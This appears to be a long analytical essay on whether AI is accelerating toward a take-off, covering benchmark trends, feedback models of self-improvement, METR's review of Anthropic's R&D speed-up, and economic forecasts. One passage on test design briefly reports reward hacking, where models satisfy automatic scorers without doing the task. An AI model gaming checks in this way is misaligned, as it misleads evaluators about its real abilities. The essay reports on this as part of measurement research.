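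The strongest public evidence for a second acceleration is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Todd notes that outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's own version, which probably gives more weight to programming, showed six months of progress in two months. He thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large increase in computing power that Anthropic could not keep repeating. He found that Opus 4.6 had been slightly above METR's trend at 50% success but on or just below it at 80%.

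The new evidence since then comes mostly from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but argues that Anthropic's internal models rule that out. The public data therefore support a step up in 2024 much better than a further acceleration in 2026, and the case for the 2026 acceleration depends on systems that outsiders can't test.

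Even with good public measurements, it would be hard to tell quickly whether growth is speeding up. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months. Three more doublings take a year if the pace is steady, and just under ten months if each doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before. Lee reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the steady pace. David Rein of METR warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

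### Sudden jumps under a smooth trend

Individual abilities can improve unevenly even when the index rises steadily. In Epoch's formula, a model far below a question's difficulty almost always fails it and a model far above almost always succeeds, so most of the change in success rate happens as ability passes through a narrow band around that difficulty. Averaging over many tests smooths these changes out.

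ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, shows how fast AI ability can grow. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which gives the fairest comparison. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called this "a meaningful step change" in a statement OpenAI published at the model's launch.

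The jump looks less abrupt when scores are converted to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where *p* is the score. Claude Opus 5 had scored about 30% in late July. The log-odds rose by about 1.1 a month from March to July and by about 1.0 a month from July to September, so an underlying ability that improved at a nearly constant rate could have produced all three scores. Three scores prove little, but someone watching only the percentages would have seen almost no progress and then a leap, even if ability was improving steadily.

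On at least one measure, AI ability does seem to have jumped. *Think Fast*, a research project, measured task horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months of that forecast, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test, but even the bottom of its full range, 8 minutes, exceeds the 2028 forecast.

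The mathematics surge of October 2026 was a different kind of jump because it produced new theorems, not answers to a fixed test. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. A Lean proof is strong evidence that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that the theorem matters, so Christiano's view that the surge outdid the previous decade still rests on expert judgement. The number of manuscripts also doesn't give a growth rate, because nobody had a comparable earlier count.

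### Running out of tests

METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't in order to find where its success rate falls. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the other 26. By the time Opus 4.6 was released, the best models were solving some of the hardest tasks in the set. Longer tasks are expensive to make, since timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

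Scores also depend on what counts as success. Models sometimes satisfy the automatic scorer without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and METR changed or dropped tasks partly because they made this easy. An evaluator can count such a run as a success or a failure, or throw it out. The choice matters most for long tasks, where one or two results can move the horizon a lot. Scores also vary with the software around a model. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day it scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's working memory.

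Nearly all these tests favour work that a computer can mark. Developers can also use reinforcement learning most easily on such work, so the tests mostly cover abilities that one would expect to improve fastest. Epoch warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much. Witkin adds that METR's original tasks involve no other people or AI agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalise mistakes.

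METR's November update includes some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show a weakness, but one round of results is not enough to tell whether the models' judgement is improving faster or more slowly than before.

Records of real work might eventually answer this question. Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to estimate that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths, or horizons, that forecasters infer from capability scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A fixed gap of 33 times would only delay progress by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work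 horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts, which directly challenges the growth rate. This evidence covers four months at one company, and staff may have started giving AI harder tasks of the same length as it improved, which would hide some of the gain.

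## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI could improve quickly for years without contributing anything to its own development, as long as companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips, but its progress would slow when the money ran short. A take-off requires AI to improve itself so strongly that progress would keep getting faster even if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call this a self-sustaining acceleration. They avoid the more familiar term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any technology that helps to improve itself, while others use it only for technology that improves itself without human help.

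### The feedback model

The usual model comes from the economics of innovation, where Charles Jones published it in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, so that if *A* doubles, developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = kR^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ could be lower, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate unless effort rises to compensate.

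If research effort stays constant, growth slows over time whenever β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is normal, and that steady progress in industries from farming to semiconductors has needed more and more research.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A* and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. This is the feedback equation from earlier, with ε = λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller, because each doubling takes $2^{-(\lambda-\beta)}$ times as long as the one before.

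| λ − β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 23 months |
| 0 | The same | 40 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 81 months |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would happen within 31 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the exponents would have to change before then, but a thousandfold improvement in under two years would still be dramatic.

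The bottom row shows that, in this model, progress still slows down when AI does all the research if ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. This contradicts a common assumption, expressed by I. J. Good, that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

AI currently supplies only part of the research effort, which makes acceleration harder to achieve. If research effort grows as $A^{s}$, the condition for acceleration becomes $s\lambda > \beta$. With *s* at 0.5, doubling the efficiency of AI software raises research effort by only about 41%, and acceleration requires λ to be more than twice β.

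### Where the loop could stall

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half spent thinking and programming and half waiting for experiments. If AI did the first half instantly, the project would still take five weeks. AI could shorten it further only by learning as much from fewer or smaller experiments, and nobody knows how far experiments can be reduced this way. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips, but its results were inconclusive.

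Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the case for a runaway loop in software. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics tend to focus on hardware. One reply is that better software gets more out of existing chips, but this reply is weaker if the software gains themselves depend on having more chips. There is evidence that they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5 a year for small ones.

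They illustrate the danger with a deliberately extreme model, in which AI ability is

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

where *T* is the computing power used for training. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases ability tenfold. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until somebody builds more data centres.

A feedback loop can also run fast for a while and then stall because AI improves only some parts of the process. If training a model involves two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them need a hundred times less, the total falls by almost half, and further work on that step saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and least in designing new kinds of model. Some of the easy targets also have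 limited room for improvement. If the programs that run on the chips already achieve half their maximum possible speed, AI can at most double it.

Each cycle of the feedback loop also takes time, since a new model must finish training before it can help build the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and argues that most economic models neglect it. Suppose every generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. The average doubling time falls from six months to three, then two, then one and a half. This growth is faster than exponential, but ability never becomes infinite on a particular date, as it would with runaway growth. Forethought concludes that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest.

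Other loops could make up for some of these limits. Better AI earns more money, which pays for the chips and data to improve it further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that feedback can run through many parts of AI development besides software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the technological and economic loops reinforce each other, so together they can make growth explosive. But power stations and chip factories take years to build, and Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calculation partly because they expect these loops to be slower.

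### What the laboratories report

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI helps them, and nearly all have risen steeply. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI for internal programming had grown a hundredfold in six months. (A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less.)

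Research depends on more than code, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If research output rose with the square root of useful code, for example, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the research. If half the new code were padding, research output would only double. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

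In September Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It is also hard to tell from this share how much AI speeds up development, because Claude may be leading the easiest quarter of the work.

Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly by comparing its models' decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models made the better decision half the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is an improvement, but choosing well between options within a project is easier than deciding which project to start.

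Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) observes in *Automating AI Research* that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks that take a person a few hours, while the best public model had a task horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. But its horizon at an 80% success rate was far shorter, so it could not yet do many of the few-hour tasks reliably.

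Staff surveys are the weakest of these measures. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, whereas technical workers in a METR survey put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. An earlier METR experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and concluded that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk.

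### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff.

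METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Other companies may have sped up less than Anthropic, or the comparison may miss their progress because the only unreleased models METR had seen were Anthropic's.

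Those unreleased models matter a great deal because the public index shows no comparable change in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. According to Zvi, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR says it is confident that the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration, because Anthropic had not begun to increase it any faster than before. But the acceleration could still have come from higher spending on the computing power that Anthropic uses to run AI agents and experiments. OpenAI's hundredfold increase shows how quickly that kind of spending can grow.

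METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%. If the speed of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the increase and everything else for 0.18. Without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The split is much less certain than this arithmetic makes it look, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

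In informal polls and interviews, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model claimed far more, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A twelvefold gain for each person and a doubling for the company can both be roughly right. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If that share measures how much research depends on labour, a twelvefold gain in labour multiplies total research effort by $12^{1/3}$, or about 2.3. The rest of the gap could come from people overestimating how much AI helps them.

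Anthropic's researchers told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, and little from AI working alone. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its latest one.

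The result has two other caveats. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Anthropic's records may also understate its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR's staff disagreed about some of the findings.

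Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and which findings depended on the removed evidence. It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full report might not be certain.

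The assessment shows that Anthropic's earlier public account was too modest. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and that the company thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

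Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check but said that revealing what drove the speed-up could help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a commercial reason to appear fast and to keep its methods secret.

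### Why twice as fast is not yet a loop

If AI made research 1.6 times as fast and this factor never changed, a doubling that used to take four months would take two and a half. Later doublings would take just as long, provided that companies kept adding enough people and chips to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress would speed up once and then hold at the new rate. For progress to keep accelerating, the factor has to keep rising as AI improves, fast enough to outweigh that growing difficulty by itself.

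METR's index result can't show whether AI is speeding up its own development. It compares one growth rate before October 2025 with another afterwards, so it can't distinguish a single increase in the growth rate from continuing acceleration. More staff and chips may also have contributed. Leading laboratories roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year.

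Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop two months before METR reported. They first needed the ratio λ/β, which they inferred from past growth. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, rising effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of ideas, so

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

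They assumed that efficiency and effort had both tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1. At that ratio, the acceleration sustains itself only if doubling the efficiency of AI software more than doubles research effort by making AI better. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch's index, so each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

They then estimated how much each point has added to engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all. If engineers are now four times as productive, each point has added about 9%. At that rate, doubling software efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5, and the feedback loop would fade without more people and chips.

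This calculation depends heavily on uncertain estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list a more recent estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that instead of threefold, with effort still tripling, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% gain would exceed. But 9% may be too high. The fourfold figure behind it comes from a staff survey about a different model, Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues believe it is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only the human part of research. If labour counts for a third, as above, the gain falls to about 3% a point, well below even the 7% threshold.

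The average may also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that each extra point now helps more than it used to, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Anthropic's newer survey figures also suggest a rise. Staff said their productivity had doubled again, from about six times to about 12 times, between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If those estimates are accurate, the gain would exceed the 15% threshold only if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. Correcting for labour's share would make the test three times as demanding.

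Better data could quickly narrow the range of plausible answers. The paper recommends that laboratories publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how fast their software efficiency is growing. It also suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, experiments are the bottleneck, and they would also limit what large numbers of AI systems doing research could achieve.

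### Skills that a computer can mark

The feedback loop requires AI to get better at AI research, but not at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate for some time while broad ones kept improving at their old pace. AI would then improve faster at mathematics and programming than at work that is harder to grade.

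METR's finding and Naam's evidence that AI has improved slowly on OpenAI's real research tasks could both be right if AI is getting better much faster at problems with a clear score than at the rest of a researcher's job. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at Anthropic, while Naam looked at everyday work at OpenAI. Naam's figures are still a serious objection to claims of a general acceleration, because if AI were speeding up its own development, the effect should show up in real research.

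If so, people would still have to decide which questions to pursue and whether a surprising result means anything. Their judgement would become the slow step as AI sped up everything else, which casts some doubt on the feedback loop. The acceleration that METR measured would then look more like a temporary burst. This would fit McCandlish's summary of METR's view, which is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

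Progress on narrow tasks could still lead to broader progress. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that is good only at raising benchmark scores. While trying to raise them further, it discovers how to learn from far fewer examples or how to keep learning while in use. Either discovery could help AI with the messy work it now does badly.

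## Does the economy show a take-off?

So far the signs of acceleration come from tests and from inside AI companies. World output, the measure in Christiano's definition of a slow take-off, is still growing at about its usual pace. World Bank figures quoted in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Environmental Quality through Technical Change* (2024) imply average growth of 3.1% a year between 2013 and 2023, or less if they include inflation. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) assumes a historical trend of 2.07%. The United States averaged 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026).

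| | Growth per year | Growth over four years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2013–2023 | 3.1% | 13% | 23 years |
| World, lower trend | 2.07% | 9% | 34 years |
| United States, 2021–2025 | 2.4% | 10% | 29 years |
| Four-year doubling | 19% | 100% | 4 years |

World output would have to grow six to nine times as fast. An American boom alone wouldn't be enough. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if its economy doubled in four years while the rest of the world grew at 3%, world output would rise by only about a third.

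### Signs that should come before the growth

A doubling of output would show a take-off only after it had happened. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus proposed six earlier signs of an "economic singularity", his term for a point beyond which improvements in computing and AI make growth rise rapidly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes these signs and follows those that are practical to measure.

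One sign is that machines can easily replace workers, and a standard model of the economy shows why this matters. Let output be

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software), *L* is labour, and ρ is higher when capital can replace labour more easily. Start with one unit of each, then multiply capital by 100 and leave labour alone. If ρ is 0.5, output rises thirtyfold and the owners of capital receive 91% of all income, up from half. If ρ is −1, output doesn't even double, because there are too few workers to go with the machines, and capital's share falls to 1%.

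A second sign of take-off is a rise in capital's share of income, which should happen if machines are replacing workers on a large scale. Nordhaus also looked for accelerating productivity growth, capital growing faster than output, computers and software making up more of the capital stock, and a growing amount of productivity improvement that official statistics miss. He concluded in 2021 that the singularity was not near.

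Stanford's Takeoff Tracker uses three of Nordhaus's six indicators: productivity growth, capital's share of income, and the importance of computers and software. It leaves out two because they are too hard to measure, and a third, the ratio of capital to output, because the researchers aren't sure which way it would move. Nordhaus expected the ratio to rise, but if machines could run most of the economy, each one might produce more and more, which would lower the ratio.

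The tracker adds energy use, output growth and interest rates, among other things. Interest rates belong there because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them more. For each of its 12 indicators, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020. It then simulates the values one would expect if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 level on that trend. A reading at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of take-off, and one between the 80th and 95th as mild. In June 2026 the readings were as follows:

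| Evidence of take-off | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, in labour productivity, in total factor productivity (output that extra labour and capital don't explain) and in energy use; real interest rates; two measures of how much of a product's price ends up with owners of capital |

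Five of the 12 indicators reached the 80th percentile, compared with the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But because the lab compares today's values with 2010, an old trend can produce a high reading just by continuing. This is true of both strong readings, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which were already rising long before ChatGPT.

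The mild readings are for what firms buy and how much power the country generates. Output and the two kinds of productivity, which measure what the economy gets in return, are all neutral.

### Money going in and effects coming out

Sales of AI have grown far faster than the economy. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported. In August 2026 The Business Times put it above $40 billion. In late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion, but such a large jump in six weeks needs confirmation. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a Reuters report that relied on a single source.

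If these figures are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.13% of world output. Christiano said revenue in the tens of trillions would make a slow take-off very likely. Even if AI revenue tripled every year, it would take about four years to reach $10 trillion.

Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $448 billion on capital investment in 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that the first four of these companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before. That increase equals about 1% of US output, but it adds less than that to US growth because the companies build partly abroad and import many of their chips. Spending on a new data centre also counts towards output in the year it is built, even if the centre is never useful.

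The share of US firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Both percentages come from the same Census Bureau question. If the share kept rising by four points every eight months, half of all firms would use AI in just under five years. But the share is a poor measure of how much work AI does in those firms.

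Employment data come closer to measuring an effect. In 2025 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to others. Their August 2026 update puts the gap at 19%. There is good reason to doubt that AI explains all of it. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found a similar decline but no strong link to whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* reports a Federal Reserve study that found about 500,000 fewer US programming jobs than expected over three years. It also reports that other researchers say the trouble for programmers and writers began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out.

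A widening gap after ChatGPT is still what one would expect if firms gave junior work to AI. But even if AI caused all of the widening, that would show that some workers had lost out, not that the economy was producing more.

### Why the effects might take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think a long delay is normal. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. They divide the process into four stages, and Narayanan gives an example of each in slides with the same title. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the products to make simple apps for themselves, and eventually whole organisations and habits adapt.

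Each stage moves at its own pace, and the early ones depend on lessons from the later ones. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero, an AI that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human in about three hours. Self-driving cars have taken some 20 years because developers have to learn from real roads, where mistakes can kill. Much of what a company knows is secret or exists only in its employees' heads, so AI can't learn it from published text.

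Safety concerns also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction in consequential decisions, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple, decades-old methods. There was reason for this caution, since one tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases when hospitals used it.

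People are also slow to use the AI tools they already have. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that few people were using ChatGPT's reasoning models almost a year after they came out. Usage rose sharply only when GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically.

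Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, even though the drawbacks are well known, and a more capable model wouldn't by itself change the institutions responsible. Their view is therefore consistent with the evidence that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, and would be even if the speed-up were much larger.

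The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion, though he is optimistic about the technology itself. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) argued that sectors with slow productivity growth tend to become a larger share of the economy over time. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people spend more of their income on services such as health care and education. Governments run or subsidise many of these sectors, which Cowen expects to adopt AI slowly and use it badly.

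Suppose such sectors make up 60% of the economy and keep growing at 2% a year. By a rough calculation, the other 40% would have to more than triple for total output to double in four years. It would have to grow even more than that, because its prices would fall as it became more productive, so it would count for less of the total.

Cowen adds, much as Yudkowsky did with his vaccine example, that regulators would still approve drugs at the old rate even if AI found ten times as many promising ones. He guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. He says this would make the world very different after a few decades, but after 30 years the extra growth would make the economy only about 16% larger than it would otherwise be.

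He also points out that growth in North America has rarely been far from 2% a year, even through wars, depressions and enormous changes in technology. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast of 20%. But growth rates have changed greatly over longer periods, though never within a few years. Davidson's figures show the doubling time of world output falling from 223 years to 15.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

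AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may never have bought a good sepsis predictor, but 76% of doctors in one study had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. They needed no committee or training course because they could talk to it much as they would to a colleague. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

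These figures show that AI gets past institutional barriers more easily than earlier software did, but they count users rather than hours of use, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since an official could set a country's tariffs after a single conversation with a chatbot.

Its more important argument is that an intelligence explosion doesn't need the whole economy to adopt AI. Adoption matters most in the laboratories, followed by governments and armed forces, and the laboratories already use their own models heavily with little regulation to slow them. On this view, slow adoption in hospitals and universities is almost no evidence of how soon superintelligence will arrive. The project also argues that AI won't necessarily always learn as slowly as self-driving cars have. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months,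 so it attributes the cars' long delay to how inefficiently present AI learns from experience, which could improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor said the reply mostly didn't address their argument. They don't think self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology. They conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement in AI would make this more likely.

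By November 2025 the two teams agreed about much of the near future. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they say that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Until then, they expect AI to spread gradually, and they expect automating one part of research to speed up the whole only modestly because some other part will hold it back. They also agree that if strong AGI were built and deployed within a decade, the result would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory, because they think it would have to learn from long use in the real world.

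They all thought the world in early 2029 would probably look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently. The mathematics surge of October 2026 is already some evidence against the forecast about science, though mathematics is unusually easy to do without contact with the outside world.

### What economists and AI experts expect

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They asked about the US economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030.

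In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work, can do years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today, but firms don't need to have adopted it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

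The respondents predicted average growth in output over two five-year periods, first on their overall view of the future and then assuming rapid AI progress. These are the median answers:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
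| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The forecast for output growth under moderate progress falls between the overall forecast and the one for rapid progress. Economists expected labour productivity to be growing by 2% a year by 2030 under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.2% under rapid progress, compared with 1.9% in 2025.

No group's median forecast is close to the 19% annual growth needed for output to double in four years. At the AI experts' median of 5.3%, doubling would take more than 13 years. The experts also gave a growth rate that they thought had only a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded. Under rapid progress, the median of these rates for 2045–2049 was 9.3%, about half the rate needed.

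The economists mostly attributed their modest forecasts to slow diffusion, as Narayanan and Kapoor do. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025.

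The growth forecasts that assume rapid AI progress are hard to accept. The small effect in 2025–2029 makes sense because the systems might arrive only at the end of that period. But by 2045, firms would have had at least 15 years to adopt AI that did most jobs better than people at no greater cost. Growth of 3.5% would require either very persistent barriers to adoption or a society that chose to use little of the AI it had. Models that assume AI has these abilities give very different results. Karger and colleagues cite one by the economist Anton Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year after AGI.

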